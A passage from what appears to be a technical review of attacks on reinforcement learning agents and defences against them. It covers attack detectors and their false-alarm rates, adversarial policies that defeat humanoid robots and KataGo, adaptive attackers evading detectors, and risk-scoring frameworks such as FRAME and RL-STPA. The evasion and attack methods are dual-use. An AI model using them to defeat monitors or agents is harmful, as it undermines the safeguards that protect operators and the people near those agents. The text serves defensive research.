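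After ten examples at one point, a new example there has a variance of 0.01, compared with 0.64 at distance 1 and almost 1 at distance 3. PolicyGuard first turns the agent's observations and actions into a compact form with an LSTM, which takes a complete episode as input. A running agent hasn't finished its episode, so PolicyGuard inserts the current step into recorded clean episodes and combines the resulting variances.

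Across seven games, Guo and Huang report an average AUC of 0.856 for triggers in the observation and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's moves. These results are fairly good for a detector that judges single steps rather than whole agents and covers both kinds of trigger, but they are still far too low for an automatic alarm. If the detector's scores for normal and triggered steps followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with false alarms on 1% of normal steps would catch only about 20% of triggered steps.

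*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for detecting an attacker who sits between the agent and its environment and controls what passes between them. The detector looks for deviations from the Bellman equation, the rule that an action's value should equal the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. With high probability, it detects the attack and avoids false alarms, even if the attacker switches the attack on and off. But this holds only under a condition called information advantage, and the probability approaches certainty only as the observation time grows without limit. This is a problem for short tasks, such as a landing that takes a few hundred steps.

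### How false alarms add up

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen report detection rates at a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of clean steps. That sounds low, but an agent takes many steps. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a clean episode of L steps is

P(false alarm in the episode) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

where p is the false-alarm rate per step. For p = 1% and 1,000 steps, this gives 99.996%, with ten false alarms in an average episode. To keep the chance at 1% per episode, p has to be about 0.001%, or one clean step in 100,000. Even measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. A developer would need about 300,000 clean steps without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than that.

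In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs, because successive observations are alike. Suppose they still affect 1% of steps but come in runs of ten. A 1,000-step episode then has one run on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. That is lower than if false alarms were independent, but a detector that stops the agent at every alarm would still be useless.

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that three in a row start at a given step is one in a million, so about 0.1% of 1,000-step episodes would contain such a run. The benefit is smaller if false alarms tend to occur in runs. The rule also misses attacks that last one or two steps, which may be long enough for a well-timed attack on a Pong agent to succeed.

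Rare attacks create another problem, as they did for the backdoor detector that watched an agent's neurons. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is under attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacked episodes with false alarms in 1% of clean ones. In 100,000 episodes:

| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 999 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% of clean episodes. This problem does not show up in tests with equal numbers of clean and attacked examples, like those of the drone and lander detectors. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.24% per step, equal to the lander detector's lowest total error rate in the table of landings, would interrupt 38% of unattacked 200-step landings if false alarms were independent.

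### Attacks, faults and unfamiliar conditions

An alarm shows that something is unusual, but an attacker is only one possible cause. A cracked lens or a loose cable can accidentally make an observation false. In unfamiliar conditions, the observation is true but the agent has little experience with similar ones. The right response depends on the cause. After an attack, the operator has to assume that the attacker may try again. A fault calls for a repair, and a new situation may call for more training.

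The table lists what each detector needs and an event that might cause a false alarm. These events are inferred from how the methods work.

| Detector | What it needs | Possible innocent cause of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values with an LSTM | The agent's network and examples of attacks | An obstacle of an unfamiliar shape |
| AD3 | A record of the agent's actions | An opponent with a new strategy |
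| Visual foresight | The policy's outputs and an accurate image predictor | A person who suddenly steps into the road |
| Curvature test | The network's gradients | A clean observation unlike those in the calibration run |
| PolicyGuard | Clean episodes with their final rewards | A correct manoeuvre that the agent seldom needs |

The pedestrian is the most worrying case. The policy brakes when it receives an image of the person, but it would keep driving if given the predicted image, which would show an empty road. Because the two responses differ greatly, the detector wrongly flags the true observation as an attack. If the agent then acts on the predicted image, it drives into the pedestrian.

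PolicyGuard has the same weakness for a different reason. Guo and Huang show that the variance for normal steps shrinks towards zero as the model sees more clean data, but only if the new steps come from the same distribution as that data. The guarantee doesn't cover a snowstorm if all the clean episodes took place in summer. In principle, the curvature test is the most specific to attacks, because it looks for traces of the attacker's search. A developer would still have to check that ordinary faults don't produce similar values.

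Testers can run the detector on clean episodes with fog, new layouts and deliberate sensor faults, and report a separate false-alarm rate for each. When independent sensors agree, this suggests that the situation is real and merely new. Disagreement suggests a false observation but can't distinguish a fault from an attack. The timing of alarms may help, since a loose cable can fail at any moment, while a skilled attacker concentrates on steps where a wrong action does the most harm. An operator would need several alarms to see this pattern.

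### What can follow an alarm

Neither the drone study nor the lander study settled what the agent should do after detecting an attack. One option is to switch to a fallback controller, either a simpler program or a more robust agent, until the danger has passed. The fallback should rely on different sensors, because it may make the same mistake if it uses the same falsified camera images. It also has to handle the situation it takes over, such as a drone already turning towards a wall.

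A more robust controller usually performs worse when nobody is attacking. Tekgul and colleagues found that an adversarially trained agent scored 30 in Freeway, compared with 34 for the ordinary agent, but it kept its score under all five attacks when they changed each pixel by at most 0.01. Using such an agent only as a fallback would limit the loss in performance to the periods after an alarm. In Pong, however, attacks twice that size made the robust agent lose almost every point. An attacker who learns how to trigger the detector could also keep the agent in its slower mode, which violates availability even if the fallback never makes a mistake.

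Where stopping is safe, the agent can simply stop when an attack is detected. Tekgul and colleagues suspended a Pong game whenever AD3 raised an alarm, and the agent lost none of its ten attacked games at either of two attack strengths. This result is weaker than it looks, because they counted a suspended game as not lost, whatever the score at the time. A warehouse robot can also stop, though this delays its work. A car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger, and a lander a few hundred metres above Mars can't stop at all.

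Human review is the most flexible response and the slowest. If each alarm in the earlier example took 15 minutes to investigate, the 1,094 alarms would take about 274 hours, and staff would spend about 250 of those hours on false alarms. After weeks of this, they might stop taking the alarms seriously. Review suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to keep using an agent after a suspicious episode. It is too slow to protect a lander on Mars, because a radio signal takes minutes to reach Earth.

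In the same example there are 999 false alarms and 95 real ones, so an automatic stop is worthwhile only if stopping a real attack prevents more than about 10.5 times the harm caused by a needless stop. Preventing a collision might easily meet that threshold, but saving a few points in a game would not.

The response can also depend on how dangerous an action is, rather than on whether an attack is suspected. Wu and colleagues describe a method that trains an adversarial policy to cause as many safety violations as possible and uses it to estimate the danger of each action. When the estimate crosses a threshold, a safety shield intervenes. This doesn't require working out whether an attacker, a broken sensor or a strange situation led the agent to choose the action. But the shield needs reasonably accurate information about the agent's surroundings, and if that information comes from the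 sensor under attack, a dangerous action may look safe.

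## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the detection rates in the previous section come from fixed attacks, which do not change when a detector is running. Adaptive attackers take the detector into account and can often get past a detector that catches nearly every fixed attack, so rates measured only on fixed attacks probably overstate the protection.

### What a fair test requires

A high detection rate may mean only that the tested attack was easy to notice. Suppose an agent normally wins 90% of its games. A strong attack cuts this to 10%, and the detector catches 95% of the attacked games early enough to prevent any harm. A milder attack cuts the win rate only to 50%, but the detector catches just 20% of those games. If the caught and missed games are otherwise alike, the harm that gets through is

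undetected damage = drop in win rate × share of attacked games without an alarm

This gives 80 × 0.05 = 4 percentage points for the strong attack and 40 × 0.8 = 32 for the milder one. An attacker who knew about the detector would choose the milder attack, so testing only the strong one would not reveal this threat. In practice, the attacks that the detector misses may be the less harmful ones, so the tester should measure the damage directly in the games where it missed an attack.

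To test a detector fairly, the tester first states what the attacker knows about the agent and the detector. The attacker might know the detector's weights, its alarm threshold, or only that it exists. The attacker then optimizes against the agent and detector together, and the tester reports damage and detection for the same episodes. Of the detectors in the previous section, the curvature test was tested against attackers who knew about it, but visual foresight and the lander detector were not. In their 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues say that many defences fail against unseen or altered attacks and that the field has no common standard for evaluating defences.

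The tester should also report how much computation the attacker used. An attack may fail because the defence is good or because the attacker stopped too early.

### Opponents trained to make an agent fail

An attacker who can't directly alter an agent's sensor readings may still influence them through actions the agent observes. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to do this in four games between simulated robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid blocker tries to stop a humanoid runner from crossing a line.

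The target agents had learned by playing against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues then froze them, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and stop changing it. To the attacker, a frozen target is just part of the environment. If a is the adversary's action and b is the target's, the chance of moving from state s to s′ becomes

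T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the target's possible actions b, and π is its policy. The attacker now has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return under T′. Gleave and colleagues solved it with PPO in 20 million steps, less than 3% of the target's training. The adversary got a reward only at the end of each game and had no access to the target's weights.

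A normal blocker won 47% of its games against the runner. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Strange behaviour alone didn't have this effect, since blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of their games.

The researchers then hid the adversary's position from the runner by replacing it with a typical starting position. The runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but lost 78% against the normal blocker, more than before. The adversary had evidently been winning by changing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

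The method worked less well in sumo. In the humanoid version, where a player loses by falling, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It won 88% of games against one target, but only 62% and 45% against two others, less than normal opponents won. It did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary is less effective when fewer numbers describe its position (15 for the four-legged robot and 24 for the humanoid). But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which could also explain the difference.

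To find out what the adversary did to the target's network, they recorded 128 activations per step for 20,000 steps against each opponent. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of 20 bell-shaped clouds, to the activations from games against a normal opponent:

p(h) = Σ wₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here h is a set of activations, and cloud k has weight wₖ, centre μₖ and spread Σₖ. A low p(h) means that the network rarely enters that state in normal play. The adversary produced the least likely activations, and an opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely. A t-SNE map also showed the adversary's games apart from the normal ones, an early example of a visual tool used on an attacked agent.

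Two of the results suggest caution about using p(h) as an alarm. The random opponent caused activations almost as unusual as those caused by the adversary, yet it was harmless in most of the games. In humanoid sumo, even other normal opponents caused activations as unlikely as the random one did, so the alarm would probably go off whenever the agent faced an unfamiliar but normal opponent.

Gleave and colleagues next retrained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10%. A runner that practised only against the adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker. One that practised against both did better, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose to 57%. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so retraining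 may have removed the original confusion.

### Repeated attacks on Go programs

The robots in these games were not especially skilled. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried the attack on a much stronger agent, KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights.

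Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program.

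Repeating the attack on the patched version produced an adversary with a different strategy. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. This cyclic attack won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. Even at ten million visits, the adversary won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program, though amateur players beat the adversary easily.

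KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before KataGo lost the ring. Displays that rely on an agent's own estimate of its return, such as ARLIN's, would therefore have shown no sign of trouble until it was too late.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence, as well as two other defences, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table compares earlier attacks with attacks trained against each defence.

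| Defence | Tested by | Wins for the earlier attack | Wins for the new attack | Visits against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | Wang and colleagues | 0% | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 0% | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, to December 2023 | Tseng and colleagues | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, to May 2024, with more positions | Tseng and colleagues | Not given | 56% | 65,536 |
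| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Tseng and colleagues | A few per cent | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of network | Tseng and colleagues | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

A developer who tested only the earlier attack would have reported the figures in the third column and thought the agent was safe. Those figures come from different amounts of search, some much smaller than in the last column, but this hardly affects the contrast between the columns. In the best-known result, Tseng and colleagues raised a cyclic adversary's win rate from 0% to 92% with 8% of the computing used for the defence. They also found an attack unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

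The nine-round defence was meant for attackers who adapt. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against it. In rounds five, six and eight the new adversary had done poorly, so a team that stopped there might have concluded that the defence worked. But the ninth adversary could beat the programs from those rounds too. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

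The last row reports a test of one possible cause. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it lost to the same strategy. They now suspect that the cause is the training, in which a program plays only against copies of itself.

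In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, Tseng and colleagues write that none of the defences "withstand adaptive attacks". That is fair, but the defences did make attacks harder. An adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, where the original cyclic adversary had won 97% against undefended KataGo. The attackers could also play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of the program, which someone attacking a power grid's controller may be unable to do.

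These studies weaken part of the survey's claim, that the lack of visual tools makes it hard to respond to adaptive attacks. People can understand the ring trick from a few game records and teach a beginner to avoid it. KataGo's developer could see the problem clearly but still could not remove it through training.

### Explanations in an attacker's hands

A tool that shows a developer where an agent is weak can also show an attacker. Tapley and Weissman, who used ARLIN's output to attack an agent, warn that explanations expose critical information about a policy.

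In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues measured how much such information helps an attacker. They trained adversaries for You Shall Not Pass and a simulated game of Pong. The training took into account a saliency method's estimate of how strongly the target was reacting to the adversary at each step. The adversaries won about 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 100% in Pong, compared with 50% and 90% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. When randomly generated explanations replaced those from the saliency method, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell to 40%, which suggests that the content of the explanations made the difference.

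The 50% that Wu, Guo and colleagues reported is well below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for the same game. The first figure is an average over eight training runs, while the second comes from the best of five adversaries. The second better reflects the threat to a defender, because a real attacker would also keep the best adversary.

The same experiment suggests that developers would achieve little by keeping explanation tools secret. Without using the target's network or any explanation from its developer, the attackers trained an imitation of the target from its observed behaviour and generated explanations of the imitation's behaviour. The resulting adversaries did about as well as those developed using the real network.

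KataGo is a more mixed example. Because it was open, Wang and colleagues could develop an attack on it, and people later used the ring trick to beat closed programs such as Tencent's FineArt. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the many enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since 2019 had found this weakness, and its developer couldn't work on a repair until somebody did.

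The case for open tools seems stronger, since an attacker can usually build a substitute and a small developer often can't. But a developer has good reason to keep the output for a particular deployed agent confidential, because a list of the agent's most damaging inputs saves an attacker work and is of little use to the public. The developer should still test the agent on the assumption that the attacker has this list.

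### Training against a learned adversary

The most direct response to adaptation is to include an adaptive opponent in training. Wu and colleagues call this competitive training in their survey and describe work by Pinto and colleagues that treats it as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

max over π, min over β, of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

The agent's policy π chooses actions aₜ, and the adversary's policy β chooses disturbances bₜ, such as a push on a robot's leg. The agent looks for the policy that performs best in the worst case.

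Training the agent and its adversary in turns may never reach that policy. For example, suppose a guard can watch one of two doors and an intruder picks one. If the guard learns to watch the left door, the intruder learns to use the right one, the guard moves to the right, and the cycle repeats. The solution is to watch each door half the time at random, which stops half the attempts whatever the intruder does. To avoid such cycles, developers can train the agent against a pool of old adversaries. The survey describes a method by Jia and colleagues that does this for robot swarms and adjusts how often each adversary appears.

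An agent can learn only from the attacks its training partner discovers. The guard's problem is easy because there are only two doors. In Go, however, the program still beat the old adversaries but lost to new variations. These took so long to find that the attacker's side used 18 times as much computing as the defender's.

Retraining an agent against an adversary may also make it worse against normal opponents. When Wu, Guo and colleagues retrained the runner in You Shall Not Pass using only games against their adversary, it beat that adversary over 95% of the time but won 16.3% of games against a normal blocker. The original runner wins about 53% of those games, by Gleave's figures. Training against both kinds of opponent should help, as it did for Gleave and colleagues, but their retrained agent still did worse against normal opponents than it had before.

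### Choosing among several policies while the agent runs

An adversarially trained agent is safer under attack but somewhat worse the rest of the time, and nobody knows beforehand how often attacks will come. A developer may therefore prefer to prepare several policies and learn during use which does best. Each policy stays frozen, so the developer can validate it before deployment.

The mathematics comes from adversarial bandit problems, in which an opponent controls the rewards. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, credit Auer and colleagues with introducing them in 1995. In a standard method, the agent picks one of K policies at random for each episode, with probabilities

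pᵢ = exp(−η Lᵢ) / Σ exp(−η Lⱼ)

Lᵢ is a running estimate of policy i's total loss, and η sets how fast the probabilities change. If an episode with policy i ends in a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, the program adds ℓ / pᵢ to Lᵢ. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how seldom the program tries some policies. Suppose there are two policies, each with a probability of 0.5, and η is 0.1. If the ordinary policy runs and fails completely, with a loss of 1, its estimated loss rises by 1 / 0.5 = 2. Its probability then falls to e^(−0.2) / (e^(−0.2) + 1), or about 0.45.

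With a suitable η, the expected total loss over T episodes exceeds that of the best single policy by at most √(2TK ln K). For two policies and 1,000 episodes, this limit is about 53 lost games. A games company might accept that, but 53 crashed drones would be more serious. Because the policy is chosen at random, the attacker also can't know for certain which one he will face.

The guarantee has other limits. If all the policies share a weakness, as all the defended Go programs did, choosing among them won't help much. The comparison also uses the attacks that actually happened, so it doesn't account for how an adaptive attacker might have behaved if the agent had used one policy throughout. The program must also receive the true result of each episode, so an attacker who can falsify the rewards could steer it towards the weakest policy.

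### Modelling the opponent's reasoning

Instead of reacting to past losses, an agent could try to predict what the attacker will do next. The ordinary Markov decision process has no place for an attacker, as Standen and colleagues noted. Gallego and colleagues add one. Their threatened Markov decision process includes the opponent's possible actions b and the agent's belief p(b | s) about which of them the opponent will choose in state s. The agent learns a Q-value for each pair of actions:

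Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r(s, a, b) + γ maxₐ′ Σ p(b′ | s′) Q(s′, a′, b′) ]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the opponent's possible next actions b′. To choose its own action, the agent averages over what the opponent might do:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(b | s) Q(s, a, b)

The guard can form the simplest belief by counting the intruder's past choices. Suppose the intruder has used the left door seven times and the right door three times. The guard starts with one imaginary observation of each, so the estimated probability of left is 8/12, or 0.667. If stopping the intruder is worth 1 and missing him is worth −1, watching the left door has an expected value of 0.667 − 0.333 = 0.333, and watching the right door has −0.333, so the guard should watch the left door.

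An intruder who is also counting will notice this and switch to the right door. Gallego and colleagues therefore let the agent model the opponent as a learner. A level-1 agent assumes the opponent has fixed habits. A level-2 agent assumes the opponent is at level 1, estimates what that opponent has learned, and responds to it. A level-2 guard would therefore watch the right door. For opponents who change their habits, the agent can multiply its old counts by a factor such as 0.9 each round, which limits its effective memory to about ten observations.

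Gallego and colleagues tested this mainly on small repeated games. In Chicken, where both players lose heavily if neither gives way, an adaptive opponent exploited a level-1 agent, but a level-2 agent did better than the same opponent. An agent that ignored its opponent often failed to settle on any strategy. In another test, an opponent hid a reward in whichever of two boxes it expected the agent to avoid. Gallego and colleagues report that agents that modelled the opponent achieved the best possible results.

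The weak point is the choice of level. An intruder who expects a level-2 guard will use the left door after all, and the guard will be watching the wrong one. Reasoning at a higher level takes more computing, and the guard still has to stop at some level. The framework also covers only one opponent. Gallego and colleagues expected it to work with deep networks, but they ran these games with simple tables.

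Many of the attacks in this field pose a more basic problem, because the agent can update its belief only if it sees what the opponent did and, at level 2, what the opponent gained. That is a reasonable assumption in a board game or a market with public trades. But an attacker who perturbs a camera image doesn't reveal his action, so the agent would need a working detector before it could start counting the attacker's actions.

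## Scoring and ranking the risks

A developer who has tested an agent in all the ways described so far will usually know of more weaknesses than they can afford to fix. To decide what to fix first, they need to estimate how likely someone is to try each threat, how often it would succeed, how often it would go undetected, and how much harm it would do.

### Turning a list into a ranking

Multiplying the four estimates gives a score:

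risk = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × P(undetected | success) × harm

The vertical bar means "given". If the first probability covers one year and the harm is in euros, the score is the expected yearly loss. The table uses invented numbers for a warehouse robot.

| Threat | Attempted | Successful | Undetected | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera tampering | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50,000 | 900 |
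| Backdoored model | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 100,000 | 1,440 |
| Camera tampering by an adaptive attacker | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 50,000 | 2,700 |

Based on the first two rows, the developer would deal with the backdoor first. But suppose the 0.3 comes from testing the detector on fixed attacks, and an attacker who knows the detector can get past it 90% of the time. The score for camera tampering would then triple, and the developer would deal with that first.

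The two threats have equal scores when the undetected share for the camera is 0.48, because 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.48 × 50,000 = 1,440. This threshold is probably more useful than either score, because the developer only needs to know whether a determined attacker could evade the detector about half the time, not the exact share.

Analysts can estimate harm from property impact, and the undetected share from the detector's misses per episode. The success rate and the undetected share must describe the same attack, because a strong attack may also be easier to detect. Combining a strong attack's success rate with a mild attack's undetected share would overstate the risk of both attacks.

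The formula also treats a detected attack as harmless. If the robot has to stop after an alarm and the delay costs 10,000 euros, the first row becomes 0.1 × 0.6 × (0.3 × 50,000 + 0.7 × 10,000) = 1,320.

### How little anyone knows about the probabilities

The chance of an attempt is usually the weakest estimate, and the surveys of attacks don't provide it. A company's own records help only a little. If it has run 20 robots for five years without a known backdoor, it can be 95% confident that the yearly rate per robot is below about 3%. If it would detect only one in five backdoors, that limit rises to about 15%.

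Past frequencies may also be misleading because attackers choose their methods. If a developer protects the camera, the same attacker may target the training data instead, so the developer must rescore the other threats after each repair.

Given all this, a single number looks far too precise. Suppose each estimate of the chance of an attempt could be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction, and each estimate of harm by a factor of 3. In the worst case the score is wrong by a factor of 15. Independent errors partly cancel, so a fairer range is

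e^√((ln 5)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 7

times higher or lower. Camera tampering then scores between about 130 and 6,300, and the backdoor between about 205 and 10,100. If these are 95% ranges and the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the backdoor is really the greater risk is about 63%, not much better than a coin toss.

A developer can draw the ranges as bars on a logarithmic scale to show the overlap. The adaptive attacker should get a separate bar, because averaging fixed and adaptive attacks would hide the adaptive case, which matters most. When two bars overlap this much, it makes sense to start with the repair that takes less work.

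### How FRAME calculates a score

In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) automated most of this work for machine learning systems in general. They call their framework the first that is both comprehensive and automated. Users must know their system well but don't need expertise in attacks.

The user picks one threat actor, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eleven are about how severe various harms would be. Another 18 cover what this actor could do, such as alter training data or send inputs to the model, and how well the system is protected. The last four are about the model, its task, its data and its field of use. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system, and FRAME converts the answers about harm and access into numbers from 0 to 1.

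A table prepared in advance links nearly 80 attacks, many of them variants of one another, to the conditions each one requires and the harms it causes. FRAME multiplies the scores of an attack's conditions to get its feasibility F, including one for how easily the actor can trigger the attack. It does this separately for digital attacks and physical ones, such as an object placed in front of a sensor. It then rescales the results:

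N = [ln(F + ε) − min] / (max − min)

Adding the small number ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The minimum and maximum are the smallest and largest values of ln(F + ε) among all the attacks, so N runs from 0 to 1.

FRAME estimates an attack's success rate by searching a dataset of published attacks for experiments on similar systems. If it finds no exact match, it relaxes the criteria in steps and gives looser matches less weight. For instance, if close matches succeeded 90% of the time and have a weight of 1, and looser matches succeeded 60% of the time and have a weight of 0.5, the estimate is (0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 80%.

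The likelihood L of an attack is N times its success rate. FRAME combines the digital and physical versions and multiplies the result by the impact I:

score = 10 × [1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical)] × I

Suppose the digital version has N = 0.8 and a success rate of 0.7, the physical version has values of 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact is 0.9. The two likelihoods are 0.56 and 0.2, which combine to 0.648. The score is then 5.83 out of 10. FRAME sets the score to zero if the actor lacks something essential, such as the model's weights for a white-box attack. It then ranks the attacks, and ChatGPT writes a scenario for each of the top five.

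The published formula for impact contains an error. It multiplies (1 − severity) over all the harms an attack causes, so worse attacks score lower. Shapira and colleagues write that impact should rise with the number and severity of the harms, so they probably meant 1 minus that product. For two harms with severities of 0.8 and 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.1 and the corrected one gives 0.9.

### The evidence for FRAME's rankings

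Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems in real use. Four came from online services: one scored customer reviews, one ranked product images, one rated how relevant products were to a search, and one filtered malicious email. Of the other two, one steered traffic in a mobile network and one selected which beams a communications satellite should activate.

People who worked on each system answered the questions and then broadly agreed with FRAME's rankings of the top threats in all six cases. Three experts on attacks also discussed each result and rated it together. They gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. For the individual attacks in the top five, their averages were 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

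These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem because everyone saw FRAME's ranking before judging it. A plausible list is easy to agree with, and rating only the top five attacks is unlikely to reveal a serious one that FRAME ranked twentieth. A better test would be to have the experts rank the attacks first and compare the two lists, or to carry out the attacks and measure the damage.

The scores also suggest that FRAME distinguishes rather poorly between systems. The top attack on all four online services was to keep submitting altered inputs and watch the model's decisions. It scored 7.48 for both the email filter and the image ranker, and 5.984 for both the review scorer and the relevance classifier. Since 5.984 is exactly 0.8 times 7.48, the likelihood was probably 0.748 in all four cases, and only the owners' severity ratings differed. Yet emails, photographs and product descriptions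 are unlikely to be equally easy to manipulate.

The dataset also has limits. ChatGPT extracted the records from papers, and a manual check of 50 found an average accuracy of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%. Attacks that work well are also more likely to be published, which may inflate the success rates.

Shapira and colleagues also showed how a defence changes a score. They multiplied the review scorer's top score of 5.984 by 0.3, the success rate of attacks after adversarial retraining in published tests. This lowered the score to 1.795 and put an attack that slows the system down in first place, with 2.849. But the original score already included a success rate. If retraining cuts an attack's success from 60% to 30%, its score should fall by half, but this formula cuts it by 70%. The 0.3 may also be too low for an attacker who adapts,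 as attacks on the defended Go programs showed. Under FRAME's formula, the original attack would return to first place if it succeeded more than 48% of the time after retraining.

### Changing the scores for an agent

The questionnaire lists reinforcement learning as a task type, but Shapira and colleagues do not describe any of the six systems as a reinforcement learning agent. The satellite system comes closest because it repeatedly observes demand and chooses beams. However, their description mentions no rewards or learned policy, and the tests did not follow an attack through a sequence of decisions.

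The success rate would need the biggest change. For a classifier, an attack succeeds when the label is wrong, but an agent's wrong action may not affect the outcome. An assessor should therefore define the success rate as the share of attacked episodes that end in the unwanted outcome. Replacing a 60% chance of changing an action with a 15% chance of causing a collision would reduce the first score in the worked example from 900 to 225.

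The severity ratings have the same problem. One question is about the harm if the model gives wrong outputs for inputs the attacker selects, but a wrong turn beside a worker is far more dangerous than one in an empty aisle. Property impact, measured at many points in an episode, could replace the single rating.

FRAME's list of conditions also leaves out timing, although attacking a quarter of the steps can do as much damage as attacking them all. Wu and colleagues name five targets of attacks on agents: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. FRAME's attacks cover altered inputs, poisoned data and altered models, and its question about physical manipulation partly covers the environment. None of its attacks changes the rewards or the chosen action, or uses an adversarial policy. To add these, an assessor would have to supply the conditions, harms and success rates for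 each.

FRAME does not separately estimate how likely an attack is to be detected, although it takes account of checks on the model's inputs. The experts suggested a question about how many queries an attack requires, since monitoring might detect a large number. FRAME also does not estimate how likely someone is to attempt an attack. Feasibility measures how easily the chosen actor could carry out an attack, but a person may have no reason to carry out an easy one.

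### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers were using failure mode and effects analysis to rank dangers long before anyone attacked a neural network. They list the ways each component can fail and often rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three ratings gives a priority number much like the risk score above. But the ratings are ranks, not quantities, so the product can mislead. For example, a failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for difficulty of detection scores 60, which puts it below a failure rated 4 on all three, which scores 64.

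This method works well for a robot's camera and motors but poorly for its policy, which has no separate components for planning or avoiding obstacles. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson developed STPA on the view that accidents result from inadequate control of a whole system, not just from broken parts. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, identifies the hazards that could lead to them, and looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation.

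Senczyszyn and colleagues applied this to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They trained it with PPO on the whole mission but tested three parts separately: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The table lists the four ways an action can be unsafe under STPA. The last column is an inference about how an attacker might cause each one, since their study covers accidents, not attacks.

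| Type of unsafe action | The drone's mistake | How an attacker might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | It doesn't avoid an obstacle | Remove the obstacle from the distance readings |
| Unnecessary | It swerves when nothing is there | Send a false echo |
| Badly timed | It turns too late | Delay the readings |
| Too weak or too short | It doesn't turn far enough | Make the obstacle seem further away |

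They then tested the drone at different wind speeds. It avoided a single tree in all 20 flights without wind, in 95% of flights at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. It avoided a cluster of three trees in 90% of flights without wind. They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resembled those in training.

That conclusion is too generous, because even after 20 successes in 20 flights, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. In calm air, the drone also came within 0.25 metres of the tree, violating one of the team's safety constraints. The team planned to retrain it in wind and to penalize flying too close to obstacles, but doesn't report the results.

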